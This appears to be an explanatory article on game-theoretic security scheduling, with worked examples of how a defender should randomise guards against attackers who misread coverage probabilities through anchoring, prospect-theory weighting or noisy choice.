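# Security games against attackers who misperceive the defender's probabilities

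## Security games and the attacker who misreads probabilities

A security game is a game-theoretic model in which a defender has more targets to protect than guards, and so posts the guards at random. An attacker watches long enough to learn how likely a guard is to be at each target, but not where the guards will be on any particular day, and then attacks one target. Security games are a type of Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds to it.

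Public agencies have used such games to write security schedules. Tambe, Jain and colleagues, in *Game Theory for Security*, describe ARMOR, which randomised road checkpoints and canine patrols at Los Angeles International Airport from 2007, and IRIS, which assigned US air marshals to flights from 2009. Both systems model an attacker who reads the defender's probabilities correctly and picks the target with the highest expected payoff.

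A long line of psychological research suggests that people do not treat a probability of 0.1 as 0.1. A human attacker who misreads the odds may therefore choose a different target from the one an accurate calculation would favour, in which case the defender has prepared for the wrong attack. Researchers have modelled this misreading mainly in two ways. One flattens the probabilities, pulling them all towards equal odds. The other uses a curve like the one in prospect theory, which inflates small probabilities and shrinks large ones.

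### Targets, guards and payoffs

Suppose the defender has M interchangeable guards to protect n targets. A pure strategy is one posting of all the guards, say to targets 1, 3 and 6. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over all such postings. Eight targets and three guards already allow 56 postings, and the number grows rapidly as the problem gets larger.

The payoffs depend only on which target the attacker hits and whether it is guarded. So the 56 numbers can be replaced by eight coverage probabilities, x_1 to x_8, where x_i is the chance of a guard at target i. In an example from *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014), a defender covers either targets 1 and 2 or targets 2 and 3, with equal probability, so the coverage probabilities are 0.5, 1 and 0.5. When any guard can go anywhere, every set of x_i between 0 and 1 that adds up to no more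 than M corresponds to some mixed strategy. The case of air marshals is harder because they must fly tours that return them to where they started, which makes some coverage vectors impossible.

Each target has four payoffs. If the attacker hits target i and meets a guard, the defender earns a reward R_i^d and the attacker suffers a penalty P_i^a. If there is no guard, the defender suffers a penalty P_i^d and the attacker earns a reward R_i^a. The only restriction is that each reward exceeds the same player's penalty, so a guard always helps the defender and hurts the attacker. The payoffs need not sum to zero, since an attacker may value a target for propaganda even when the defender would lose little there.

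The expected utilities from an attack on target i follow directly, and Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013), in *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*, write them as

U_i^a(x_i) = x_i P_i^a + (1 − x_i) R_i^a for the attacker,

U_i^d(x_i) = x_i R_i^d + (1 − x_i) P_i^d for the defender.

Both are straight lines in x_i, and much of the computation depends on that.

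### Commitment and the strong Stackelberg equilibrium

In these games, announcing a strategy in advance never hurts a player who can announce a mixed strategy. *Commitment to Correlated Strategies* (Conitzer and Korzhyk, 2011) gives an example with two actions per player, in which the first player earns 1 when both move at once. If she instead commits to an action that would be foolish in the simultaneous game, she earns 2, because the other player responds differently. If she commits to an even mix of her two actions, she earns 2.5.

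The standard solution for such games is the strong Stackelberg equilibrium. It has three conditions: the defender's commitment is the best available given how the attacker will respond, the attacker responds optimally to any commitment, and an attacker who is indifferent between targets picks the one the defender prefers. The last condition looks like wishful thinking. Tambe and colleagues give a game with two targets that shows its effect with just one guard.

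| Target | Defender, guard present | Defender, no guard | Attacker, guard present | Attacker, no guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | −10 | −1 | 1 |

The two targets are worth the same to the attacker, who therefore attacks the one with lower coverage. The defender would much rather have the attack at target 1, and so covers it as much as possible without driving the attacker to target 2. The limit is an even split, x_1 = x_2 = 0.5, where the attacker is indifferent. At that split, an attack on target 1 gives the defender 5 and an attack on target 2 gives −5, and under the tie-breaking rule the attacker chooses target 1.

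The usual defence of the rule, which is sound for a perfectly rational attacker, is that the defender can get nearly the same result without it. If x_1 = 0.49 and x_2 = 0.51, the attacker strictly prefers target 1 (0.02 against −0.02), and the defender gets 4.9. Without the rule, the defender could get ever closer to 5 but never reach it, so no best commitment would exist. But the defender's gain depends on the attacker noticing a difference of 0.04. If the attacker mistakenly attacks target 2, the defender gets −4.9.

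A very cautious defender would play maximin, the commitment with the best guaranteed result whichever target the attacker hits. Here that means keeping the guard at target 2 permanently, which guarantees a payoff of 0. Most work on imperfect attackers seeks a strategy that does better than maximin on average and is less sensitive than the equilibrium to the attacker's mistakes.

Korzhyk and colleagues studied attackers who cannot watch the defender. They proved that if a guard who can cover a set of targets can also cover any subset of it, every strong Stackelberg strategy is also a Nash equilibrium strategy, meaning that it remains a best response when both sides move at once. A defender in such a game can therefore use the same strategy whether or not the attacker is watching. The result does not cover attackers who watch the defender but draw the wrong conclusion.

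### Finding the commitment against a rational attacker

The oldest method, which Conitzer and Korzhyk review, is to guess the attacker's choice and check every guess. For each target t, find the coverage that is best for the defender among all those that make t the attacker's best choice:

maximise U_t^d(x_t), subject to U_t^a(x_t) ≥ U_j^a(x_j) for every other target j, with the x_i between 0 and 1 and adding up to at most M.

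Since the utilities are linear, this is a linear program, which computers solve quickly. The defender solves one for each target and keeps the best solution. In the two-target game, both programs return an even split, worth 5 for target 1 and −5 for target 2, so the defender takes the solution for target 1.

The alternative is to put the guess inside the optimisation. Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues (2008), in *Playing Games for Security*, did this with DOBSS, the algorithm behind ARMOR. It is a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), meaning a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Written for coverage probabilities, the idea is to give each target a variable q_i that equals 1 if the attacker chooses it and 0 if not, to let exactly one q_i equal 1, and to require

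0 ≤ a − U_i^a(x_i) ≤ K(1 − q_i) for every i,

where K is a very large constant. The left-hand inequality forces a to be at least as large as the attacker's utility from any target. For the chosen target the right-hand side is zero, so a must equal the utility of that target, which makes it the best one. For all the others K is so large that the right-hand inequality has no force. A similar constraint, d ≤ U_i^d(x_i) + K(1 − q_i), ties the defender's payoff d to the chosen target alone, and the program maximises d.

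With a single type of attacker there is little need for DOBSS, because the linear programs already run in polynomial time. DOBSS is useful when the defender faces several possible types with different payoffs. That problem is NP-hard, and the older method has to treat every combination of the types' choices as a separate case. DOBSS instead gives each type its own q variables. This layout also suits imperfect attackers, because a modeller can replace U_i^a in the constraint with whatever the attacker is assumed to maximise.

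### Three departures from rationality

An attacker can depart from rationality in three separate ways: by misperceiving the probabilities, by valuing outcomes unevenly (a loss of 3 might hurt more than a gain of 3 pleases), or by choosing with noise, so that the best target is only the most likely choice. In the two-target game above, misperception does no harm, because both targets offer the attacker the same payoffs and any distortion that keeps the lower coverage looking lower leaves the choice unchanged. Uneven valuation is harmless there for the same reason. Noise does serious harm, because the attacker sometimes picks the target with higher coverage. When the targets' payoffs differ, misperception matters too, because the attacker must weigh coverage against reward.

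The departures are easy to confuse because published models tend to combine them. Prospect theory combines misperception with uneven valuation. COBRA, the algorithm in Pita, Jain and colleagues' *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games* (2010), combines misperception with a form of noise. When one of these models outperforms the rational one, that result alone does not show which departure accounts for the improvement.

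### Flattening

Pita and colleagues took their distortion from research on anchoring. People who know nothing about a set of possible events tend to give each the same probability, and once evidence arrives they are slow to move away from that starting point. If X is the set of events, p the true probability of one of them and α a number between 0 and 1, the perceived probability is

p′ = (1 − α)p + α/|X|.

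At α = 0 the attacker sees the truth, and at α = 1 the attacker sees only equal odds.

In COBRA, X is the set of the defender's pure strategies. In a game with eight doors and three guards, |X| is 56, the number of ways to post the guards, and the attacker's anchor gives each posting an equal chance. Each door has a guard in 21 of the 56 postings, a fraction of M/n = 3/8. The attacker therefore perceives the coverage of door i as (1 − α)x_i + α(M/n). With α = 0.25, a door with coverage 0.8 looks like 0.69 and a door with coverage 0.1 looks like 0.17. The perceived values are wrong, but they still add up to three, the number of guards.

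The parameter α can naturally be read as the attacker's lack of information. Pita and colleagues set it high for an attacker who will see few patrols and low for one who watches often and carefully. They considered having the attacker update by Bayes' rule instead, but preferred anchoring, partly because it fits the psychological evidence better and partly because a Bayesian model would require the defender to know which days the attacker had watched.

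### Curved weighting functions

In *Prospect theory*, Kahneman and Tversky (1979) proposed that people evaluate gains and losses instead of final wealth, and that they multiply the value of each outcome by a decision weight where expected utility theory uses the probability. The weights are generally lower than the probabilities, except when the probabilities are small. A decision weight need not be a mistaken belief, since someone can understand that a probability is 10% and still choose as if it were 19%. The effect on the defender is the same either way, because only the attacker's choice matters, but better surveillance should correct flattening and might not change the weighting curve.

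Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, supplied the formula that most later work borrows:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

When γ = 1, the weight equals the probability. When γ is below 1, the function has an inverse-S shape, steep near 0 and 1 and shallow in between. Tversky and Kahneman estimated γ from 25 graduate students' choices between gambles and sure amounts, and the median was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. They recommended the formula for probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95. They warned that outside this range people may greatly overweight a small probability or ignore it altogether, which is a problem for modelling targets that the defender rarely guards.

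Two other curves are common. The economist Drazen Prelec's has a one-parameter version,

w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^γ),

which crosses the diagonal at p = 1/e, about 0.37, whatever the value of γ. The function named after Richard Gonzalez and George Wu has two parameters:

w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ).

Here γ sets the curvature and δ raises or lowers the whole curve. In both functions, a γ above 1 reverses the pattern and produces an S-shaped curve that underweights small probabilities and overweights large ones. For example, the Gonzalez-Wu form with γ = 2 and δ = 1 reduces 0.1 to 0.012 and raises 0.9 to 0.988. Some experiments with security games suggest this S-shaped pattern.

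With typical inverse-S parameters, the computed curves are close to one another, and to flattening, over most of the range. The flattening column uses α = 0.25 with three guards and eight targets.

| True probability | Tversky-Kahneman, gains (γ = 0.61) | Tversky-Kahneman, losses (γ = 0.69) | Prelec (γ = 0.65) | Gonzalez-Wu (γ = 0.44, δ = 0.77) | Flattening (α = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.055 | 0.040 | 0.067 | 0.093 | 0.101 |
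| 0.10 | 0.186 | 0.170 | 0.179 | 0.227 | 0.169 |
| 0.50 | 0.421 | 0.454 | 0.455 | 0.435 | 0.469 |
| 0.90 | 0.712 | 0.775 | 0.793 | 0.669 | 0.769 |
| 0.99 | 0.912 | 0.945 | 0.951 | 0.853 | 0.836 |

Weighting functions and flattening differ mainly at the ends. Every weighting function leaves 0 at 0 and 1 at 1, so an attacker sees an unguarded target as unguarded and a permanently guarded one as safe. Under flattening with these numbers, the unguarded target appears to have coverage of 0.09 and the fully guarded one 0.84. Weighted probabilities can also be incoherent. On the Tversky-Kahneman gains curve, the weights for probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 sum to 0.90, so they cannot be coherent probabilities for two events of which exactly one must happen.

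Anchoring can produce an inverse-S curve as well as straight-line flattening. Pita and colleagues mention a second anchoring model from the psychological literature, in which the perceived odds of an event are its odds under equal chances raised to the power α, times its true odds raised to the power 1 − α. This is equivalent to the Gonzalez-Wu function with γ = 1 − α and δ equal to the equal-chance odds raised to the power α. Pita and colleagues chose the straight-line version because the odds version does not fit easily into a MILP.

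Here, the defender computes with the true probabilities and the attacker misreads them. Other studies, such as *Behavioral and Game-Theoretic Security Investments in Interdependent Systems Modeled by Attack Graphs* (Abdallah, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2020), consider the reverse case. In that paper, defenders perceive the chance of a successful attack through Prelec's curve and can end up investing in ways that leave their assets more vulnerable.

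### Values and prospects

Prospect theory's other component is the value function. For an outcome C, measured from a reference point at zero,

V(C) = C^a if C ≥ 0, and V(C) = −θ(−C)^b if C < 0.

Tversky and Kahneman's median estimates were 0.88 for both exponents and 2.25 for θ. The exponents make each further unit of gain or loss matter slightly less than the one before. The loss-aversion parameter θ makes losses count a little more than twice as much as gains of the same size.

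Yang and colleagues combined the two components into the prospect of attacking a target, which takes the place of expected utility:

prospect(i) = w(x_i) V(P_i^a) + w(1 − x_i) V(R_i^a).

The attacker picks the target with the highest prospect. One gate in the online experiment shows what each component contributes. It had coverage 0.59, a reward of 8 and a penalty of −3, so its expected utility was 1.51. Applying only the weighting function, with γ = 0.61 throughout, raises this slightly to 1.60. Applying only the value function lowers it from 1.51 to −0.93, and applying both gives −0.43. Almost all of the change at this gate comes from loss aversion rather than misread probabilities, because coverage of 0.59 is in the middle of the range, where the curve compresses both probabilities by a similar amount. The weighting would matter more at a gate with coverage of 0.05.

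The formula has the same form as the 1979 version of prospect theory, which weights each probability separately. Tversky and Kahneman replaced that version with cumulative prospect theory in 1992 because separate weights can lead a decision maker to prefer a gamble that is worse in every respect, and because the older theory does not extend well to gambles with many outcomes. In the cumulative version, the weight of a gain is the weighted probability of doing at least that well minus the weighted probability of doing strictly better. The weight of a loss is the weighted probability of doing at least that badly minus the weighted probability of doing strictly worse.

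For an attack with one possible gain and one possible loss, the change comes to almost nothing. The only gain is R_i^a. The chance of doing at least that well is 1 − x_i, and the chance of doing better is zero. Its weight is therefore w⁺(1 − x_i) − w⁺(0), which is just w⁺(1 − x_i). By the same steps the weight of the loss is w⁻(x_i). The cumulative value of the attack is

w⁻(x_i) V(P_i^a) + w⁺(1 − x_i) V(R_i^a),

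the original formula except that gains and losses may have separate curves. If the curves are the same, the theories coincide, as Tversky and Kahneman note for all two-outcome gambles. With their separate estimates, 0.61 and 0.69, the gate above has a prospect of −0.69 instead of −0.43.

This depends on where the attacker's reference point lies. If the attacker counts even capture as a gain, or even success as a loss, both outcomes fall on the same side of the reference point. The two weights must then add up to 1 in either version of the theory, and the formula that Yang and colleagues use no longer applies. They avoid the problem by setting the reference point at zero in games where every penalty is negative and every reward is positive.

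### Noisy choice

The attackers described so far always pick whatever looks best to them. Quantal response drops that assumption. The probability of an attack on target i is

q_i = exp(λU_i^a(x_i)) / Σ_k exp(λU_k^a(x_k)),

so better targets attract more attacks and costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. At λ = 0 the attacker chooses blindly, and as λ grows the behaviour approaches perfect rationality. Yang and colleagues estimated λ = 0.76 from the choices in an earlier experiment by Pita and colleagues. Put that attacker into the two-target game at coverage 0.49 and 0.51, and target 1 draws 50.8% of the attacks. The defender's expected payoff drops from 4.9 to about 0.07. One might object that λ depends on the units of payoff, and the payoffs in this game are about a tenth the size of those in the experiments. A λ ten times as large still leaves the defender with only 0.74.

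COBRA handles noise without assigning probabilities to the attacker's choices. It assumes the attacker may choose any target whose perceived utility is within ε of the best, and the defender prepares for the choice that would hurt the defender most. Pita and colleagues proved that when ε is more than twice the largest absolute value of the attacker's payoffs, the defender's strategy is exactly maximin.

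Subjective utility quantal response, or SUQR, keeps the choice rule and discards expected utility. The attacker scores each target by a weighted sum of its visible features,

Û_i = w_1 x_i + w_2 R_i^a + w_3 P_i^a,

and q_i is proportional to exp(Û_i). The weights come from data, and w_1 is normally negative. The three weights also set the noise level, so there is no separate λ. The difference from expected utility is larger than it looks. For an attacker who computes expectations, an extra 0.1 of coverage costs 2 units at a target with payoffs of 10 and −10, and only 0.2 at a target with payoffs of 1 and −1. Under SUQR it costs the same at both. A modeller can also put a curved w(x_i) in place of x_i, which brings misperception back into a model that had no probabilities to multiply.

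Noise and misperception are hard to measure separately when an attacker has both. Suppose an attacker flattens the probabilities and then chooses by quantal response. If every target offers the same payoffs, only the product λ(1 − α) affects the choices, so strong flattening with little noise produces the same choices as accurate perception with a lot of noise. Varying the payoffs across targets separates the two effects, because flattening makes the attacker less sensitive to coverage but not to reward or penalty.

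## What misperception does to the defender's best commitment

An attacker who misreads coverage but chooses without noise still attacks whichever target looks best. The defender therefore still has to make the attacker prefer a particular target, then guard it as heavily as possible without making the attacker switch to another. Misperception changes how heavily the defender can guard that target. A game with one guard and two targets is small enough to solve by hand for each kind of attacker.

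| Target | Defender, guard present | Defender, no guard | Attacker, guard present | Attacker, no guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −6 | −2 | 6 |
| 2 | 1 | −2 | −2 | 2 |

Let x be the coverage of target 1. The guard is always on duty, so target 2 has coverage 1 − x. The defender gets 8x − 6 from an attack on target 1 and 1 − 3x from an attack on target 2. The maximin commitment is x = 7/11, or 0.636, where the two lines cross and either attack gives the defender −0.91.

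### Four attackers

The attacker's values for outcomes stay linear here, so attackers differ only in how they perceive coverage. An attacker puts weight v on the guard being at target 1 and weight u on the guard being at target 2. Target 1 is worth −2v + 6u to the attacker, and target 2 is worth 2v − 2u. These are equal when 4v = 8u, or v/u = 2, so every attacker in this game is indifferent when the guard seems twice as likely to be at target 1 as at target 2. The attacker chooses target 1 if the ratio is lower and target 2 if it is higher.

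A rational attacker uses the true probabilities, so x/(1 − x) = 2 and x = 0.667. At that value of x, the defender gets −0.67 if the attacker picks target 1 and −1.00 if the attacker picks target 2. Under the usual tie-breaking rule, the attacker picks target 1.

Suppose the attacker flattens probabilities with α = 0.25. With two postings, equal odds are one half, so the attacker sees target 1's coverage as 0.75x + 0.125. This equals 0.667 when x = 0.722. The defender can therefore guard target 1 more of the time without deterring the attacker from it, which improves the defender's result to −0.22.

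The third attacker weights probabilities by the Tversky-Kahneman curve with γ = 0.64, a value Yang and colleagues used for some of their prospect-theory attackers. The formula looks awkward, but its denominator is the same for x and for 1 − x, so it cancels:

π(x)/π(1 − x) = (x/(1 − x))^γ = 2.

The true odds must be 2^(1/0.64), or 2.95, which gives x = 0.747 and a result of −0.02. The defender almost breaks even.

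The fourth attacker has an S-shaped curve, included because *Human Adversaries in Opportunistic Crime Security Games* reported that players weighted probabilities in a way that contradicts prospect theory. With the Gonzalez-Wu function at δ = 1 and γ = 1.6, the denominators cancel again, which they do only when δ = 1. The attacker is indifferent when the odds x/(1 − x) equal 2^(1/1.6), or 1.54, so the tie falls at x = 0.607. There the defender would lose 1.15 from an attack on target 1, which has too little coverage, but only 0.82 from an attack on target 2. The defender therefore steers this attacker to target 2, and the tie-breaking rule works in the other direction.

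| Attacker | Coverage of target 1 | Target attacked | Defender's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 0.667 | 1 | −0.67 |
| Flattening, α = 0.25 | 0.722 | 1 | −0.22 |
| Inverse-S, γ = 0.64 | 0.747 | 1 | −0.02 |
| S-shaped, γ = 1.6 | 0.607 | 2 | −0.82 |
| Any (maximin) | 0.636 | either | −0.91 |

### Balancing the perceived targets

In all four solutions, the defender works out what coverage the attacker should see for the targets to balance, then chooses the true coverage that will look like that. The defender therefore widens differences in coverage that the attacker understates, as under flattening or an inverse-S curve, and narrows those the attacker overstates.

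Flattening gives the rule a simple formula. With M guards and n targets as before, let x* be the perceived coverage the defender wants at a target. Setting (1 − α)x + αM/n equal to x* and solving gives

x = (x* − αM/n)/(1 − α).

Equivalently, x − M/n = (x* − M/n)/(1 − α). The defender multiplies each target's distance from the average coverage by 1/(1 − α), which is 4/3 when α = 0.25. With three guards and eight targets, a target that should look 60% covered needs true coverage of 67.5%, and one that should look 20% covered needs about 14%. Because the scaling is around the average, the true coverages still add up to M whenever the perceived ones do, so the defender needs no extra guards.

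The formula fails when it gives a coverage below 0 or above 1. In the two-target game, this happens when α exceeds 2/3. Such an attacker prefers target 1 even when it is always guarded, and the defender collects the full reward of 2. No weighting function can produce this result. Even with a very shallow inverse-S curve, an attacker still sees an always-guarded target 1 as a certain loss and goes to target 2.

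For the two curved attackers, the rule applies to odds. The perceived odds must be 2, so the true odds must be 2^(1/γ). With more than two targets, the weights for coverage need not add up to the number of guards, so the defender has to search numerically for a level of attractiveness at which covering the balanced targets uses exactly the available guards.

Balancing also requires the defender to choose which of the tied targets to steer the attack to, and a distortion can change the best choice. Let t be the coverage of target 1 at which a given attacker is indifferent between the two targets. The defender gets 8t − 6 if the attack comes to target 1 and 1 − 3t if it comes to target 2. The defender should therefore steer the attack to target 1 if t is above 0.636, the maximin coverage, and otherwise to target 2.

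An attacker's misperception can hurt the defender even when the defender knows about it. As the attacker moves from accurate perception to a mild S-shape, t falls from 0.667 towards 0.636 and the defender's result falls from −0.67 to −0.91. The result then recovers as the curve gets steeper, but the defender does better than against a rational attacker only when γ exceeds about 3.1. Inverse-S curves and flattening help this defender because they push t further above the maximin coverage. In a game where the rational attacker's t was below the maximin coverage, a little flattening towards equal odds could move t in the direction that hurts the defender.

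If the attacker is loss-averse and counts losses at 2.25 times their size, both penalties become −4.5 and the ratio needed for a tie drops from 2 to 1.62. With the inverse-S curve, the tie then occurs at x = 0.679, close to the rational attacker's 0.667. The two components of prospect theory nearly cancel here, so a defender who saw only which targets were attacked could mistake this attacker for a rational one.

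### The price of a wrong guess

Each of these commitments suits one attacker. The next table gives the defender's result when the defender uses the commitment in the row against the attacker in the column, with the attacker breaking ties as the commitment assumes.

| Planned for (coverage of target 1) | Rational | Flattening | Inverse-S | S-shaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational (0.667) | −0.67 | −0.67 | −0.67 | −1.00 |
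| Flattening (0.722) | −1.17 | −0.22 | −0.22 | −1.17 |
| Inverse-S (0.747) | −1.24 | −1.24 | −0.02 | −1.24 |
| S-shaped (0.607) | −1.15 | −1.15 | −1.15 | −0.82 |
| Maximin (0.636) | −0.91 | −0.91 | −0.91 | −0.91 |

A defender who plans for an inverse-S attacker but faces a rational or S-shaped one gets −1.24, because the heavy guard on target 1 drives the attacker to target 2, which is left weakly guarded. A defender who plans for an S-shaped attacker but faces a rational or inverse-S one gets −1.15, because the attacker hits a thinly guarded target 1. Both payoffs are worse than the maximin payoff, which the defender can get without a model of the attacker.

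The plan for a rational attacker does better in this table than its assumption of rationality would suggest. It does worse than maximin only against the S-shaped attacker, by 0.09. Against the inverse-S attacker, it yields 0.64 less than the best plan but is still safe, because that attacker goes to target 1 as intended. If the defender is unsure whether the attacker is rational or has the inverse-S curve, planning for the curve is better on average only when the probability of the curve is above about 47%.

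Even with the right family of curves, the defender can lose by misestimating γ, and overestimating the distortion hurts the defender far more than underestimating it by the same amount. Suppose the defender plans for 0.64. If the attacker's γ is really 0.61, Tversky and Kahneman's figure for gains, the defender loses nothing, because the attacker would tolerate slightly more coverage and still attacks target 1. If γ is really 0.69, their figure for losses, the attacker is indifferent at a coverage of 0.732. The planned coverage of 0.747 is then too high, so the attacker switches targets and the defender gets −1.24 instead of −0.02.

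That asymmetry suggests setting coverage at 0.70 as a simple precaution. The defender then gets −0.40 against the flattening attacker and against every attacker with a Tversky-Kahneman curve and γ below about 0.82. This gives up most of the gain from knowing the attacker's curve exactly, but it doesn't require that knowledge. A rational attacker, though, still attacks target 2 at this coverage, which gives the defender −1.10.

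The pattern also appears with more than two targets. Yang and colleagues examined the defender's results against each human player separately, and maximin generally had the best worst case. Plans designed for a perfectly rational attacker or a noiseless prospect-theory attacker had the lowest worst cases. Both kinds of plan assume that the attacker will choose one predicted target, and they leave the defender exposed when a player chooses another.

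### Fragile ties

Even when the defender has the right curve and parameter, the result depends on how the attacker breaks a tie. At coverage of 0.747, the inverse-S attacker is indifferent between targets 1 and 2, so the model allows either choice. If the attacker chooses target 2 instead of target 1, the defender's result drops from −0.02 to −1.24.

Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, proved that mixed strong Stackelberg equilibria are almost always unstable, meaning that the follower has another best response that leaves the leader worse off. If the follower's payoffs are fixed and the leader's are drawn at random from any continuous distribution, then with probability one the leader's best commitment is unique and is either pure or mixed and unstable. If the follower's payoffs are random as well, the best commitment is either pure and stable or mixed and unstable.

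The proof divides the leader's strategies into regions, one for each follower action, in which that action is a best response. These regions have flat sides, and the leader's payoff is linear within each one, so its maximum lies at a corner. A corner where the leader randomises also belongs to a neighbouring region, where a different action is a best response. With random payoffs, the probability that the two actions give the leader the same payoff at that corner is zero. Zero-sum games are the exception, because the leader is indifferent between the two actions whenever the follower is.

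The theorem applies exactly to games with one guard and two targets, because the defender's four payoffs can vary freely. It does not quite apply to larger security games. With three guards and eight targets, for example, the defender's payoff table has 448 entries but only 16 distinct parameters, so it is not a draw from a continuous distribution over all tables.

When guards can go anywhere, a more direct argument reaches the same conclusion and allows for misperception. Suppose the attacker strictly prefers target t, which is not fully guarded. The defender can move a little coverage from another target to t. If the distortion is continuous and the shift is small enough, the attacker still prefers t, and the defender is better off. So the best commitment must leave the attacker indifferent between t and another target, unless t is already fully guarded or the defender has no coverage elsewhere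 to move. This holds for flattening and for both curves.

How much the attacker's tie-breaking matters to the defender depends on the distortion. In the two-target game, the defender's payoffs from the good and the bad response differ by |11t − 7|, where t is the coverage at which the attacker is indifferent. The difference is 0.33 for the rational attacker, 0.94 for the flattening attacker and 1.22 for the inverse-S attacker. It is zero only when t is the maximin coverage. So the more the defender gains from exaggerating target 1's coverage, the more it loses if the attacker breaks the tie the other way.

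Bulinski and colleagues also bounded the chance that the difference is negligible. If the leader's payoffs are drawn uniformly between −W and W, the probability that the best commitment is mixed and the difference is at most Δ is of order Δ/W as W grows. They note that this does not imply that the difference is large in most games, because the best commitment may be pure in many of them.

In almost all games, the defender can still break the tie by giving up a little coverage, provided the attacker acts on a tiny difference. Suppose the defender facing the inverse-S attacker reduces coverage from 0.747 to 0.737. The attacker now prefers target 1 by 0.08, on payoffs that run from −2 to 6. The defender gets −0.10 if the attacker acts on that preference and −1.21 if not. With quantal response at λ = 0.76, the attacker picks target 1 only about 52% of the time, and the defender averages −0.64.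 Bulinski and colleagues recommend planning against every response within some margin of the attacker's best, as COBRA does with ε.

Giving up a little coverage sometimes does not work. Suppose two neighbouring buildings are worth the same to the attacker, and a single patrol always protects both or neither. Every commitment then gives both buildings the same coverage, so no adjustment will make the attacker prefer the one the defender would rather see attacked.

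Sinha (2026), in *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures*, found a different obstacle in games where the payoffs also depend on an uncertain environment and both players are risk-averse. In one of his examples, the follower wants to match the leader's action. The leader's payoff depends on the follower's action and on which of two equally likely states of the environment occurs, and a risk-averse leader does best if the follower mixes evenly between the two actions. If the leader also mixes evenly, the follower is indifferent and might do so. At any other mix, even one very close to even, the follower plays a single action with certainty, so the leader has no way to secure the even split that the optimistic equilibrium assumes. This problem does not arise in the two-target game, because the defender wants the attacker to choose a single target and can make that target the attacker's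 strict favourite by slightly reducing its coverage.

### What exactly the attacker reweights

So far the attacker has distorted the chances that the guard is at target 1 and at target 2. In this game, each of these is both the probability of a whole posting and the coverage of a target. In most games posting probabilities and target coverages differ, and it matters which the attacker distorts.

When an attacker flattens over postings, as in the model of Pita and colleagues, the defender's result can depend on how the postings are listed, even if the protection is identical. Suppose the guard at target 2 can stand at the front or at the back, with exactly the same effect. The list now has three postings, so the attacker starts from a chance of one third for each, which gives target 1 a starting coverage of 1/3 instead of 1/2. To make target 1 look 0.667 covered, the defender needs true coverage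 of 0.778, and the result rises from −0.22 to +0.22. If the guard at target 1 has the two positions instead, the starting coverage for target 1 is 2/3, the required coverage falls to 0.667, and the result is −0.67.

Curved weighting of postings has the same defect. Suppose the defender uses the commitment for the inverse-S attacker but divides target 1's coverage of 0.747 evenly between two positions. The curve weights a probability of 0.747 as 0.589, but it weights each half as 0.365, for a total of 0.730. The guard now seems about 2.5 times as likely to be at target 1 as at target 2, so the attacker switches to target 2. To restore the balance while still dividing the time evenly, the defender must return to x = 0.667. The three postings then each have a probability of one third, and any weighting function gives equal weights to equal probabilities.

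A defender who believed that attackers reweight postings would have an odd incentive to invent redundant positions at target 2. Whether that would fool anyone depends on how attackers divide up the possibilities. Fox and Rottenstreich (2003), in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, asked people about the same event in two ways. Asking whether Sunday will be hotter than any other day next week suggests two possibilities, so a person who knows nothing starts from 1/2. Asking whether the hottest day of next week will be Sunday suggests seven, so that person starts from 1/7. In four studies, people's answers leaned towards the starting point the wording suggested.

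Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found the same bias when they varied the set of events people judged. The bias shrank as people knew more about the subject, which is consistent with treating α as a lack of information, but top experts in decision analysis still showed it.

Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated much of the 2003 work with 603 Americans recruited online. They judged the replication mostly successful, with weaker effects. Two parts lacked consistent support, and one of them was the only part in which people chose between options, as an attacker does, instead of stating a probability. In the original version of that study, 23% took the riskier option under one wording and 11% under the other. People in these studies also had to judge probabilities they had not been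 told, whereas Yang and colleagues showed the coverage of every gate on the screen. The evidence that people lean towards equal odds therefore applies better to an attacker who has watched a few patrols than to one who has read the exact figures.

If the lean is real, the wording of the attacker's question matters as well as the list of postings. An attacker who asks which three of eight gates have guards starts from 3/8 for each gate, while one who looks at a single gate and asks whether it has a guard may start from 1/2. With α = 0.25, a gate with coverage of 0.1 looks like 0.20 to the second attacker instead of 0.17, and that attacker's perceived coverages add up to 3.25 when the true ones add up to 3.

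Models can avoid the dependence on lists. Yang and colleagues apply the weighting function to each target's coverage, which is a single number however many postings contribute to it. Cumulative prospect theory combines outcomes of equal value before weighting them, so it avoids the dependence even if the attacker considers each posting separately.

The risk-averse follower in Sinha's model reads the leader's probabilities correctly and averages over them, then gives extra weight to the states of the environment in which the resulting payoff is low. In his main case, a state with probability p and payoff z gets a weight proportional to p·exp(−θz), where θ measures aversion to risk. With two equally likely states, payoffs of 1 and 0, and θ = 1, the state with payoff 0 gets a weight of 0.73. Splitting a state into two identical halves doesn't change the result, because each half has half the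 probability and so gets half the weight. The model does not describe misread coverage, since a poacher of this kind would estimate the rangers' patrols accurately and worry too much about the weather.

For games with several steps, *Anchoring Theory in Sequential Stackelberg Games* (Karwowski, Mańdziuk and Żychowski, 2019) distinguishes between global and local distortion. The follower sees probabilities as more even than they are in both cases, but global distortion applies to the probabilities of the leader's complete plans, while local distortion applies to those at each decision point.

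Suppose a patrol turns left with probability 0.8 and right with probability 0.2. If it turns left, it goes on to gate A with probability 0.9 or gate B with probability 0.1. If it turns right, it can only go to gate C. Formally, a complete plan specifies an action at every decision point, including those the patrol never reaches, so there are four plans. In two of them the patrol turns right, and they differ only in what it would have done on the left. The definition itself therefore creates equivalent postings of the kind described above. With α = 0.25, the attacker perceives the following.

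| Patrol ends at | True probability | Global, four plans | Global, equivalent plans merged | Local, every step | Local, last step only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate A | 0.72 | 0.603 | 0.623 | 0.580 | 0.640 |
| Gate B | 0.08 | 0.123 | 0.143 | 0.145 | 0.160 |
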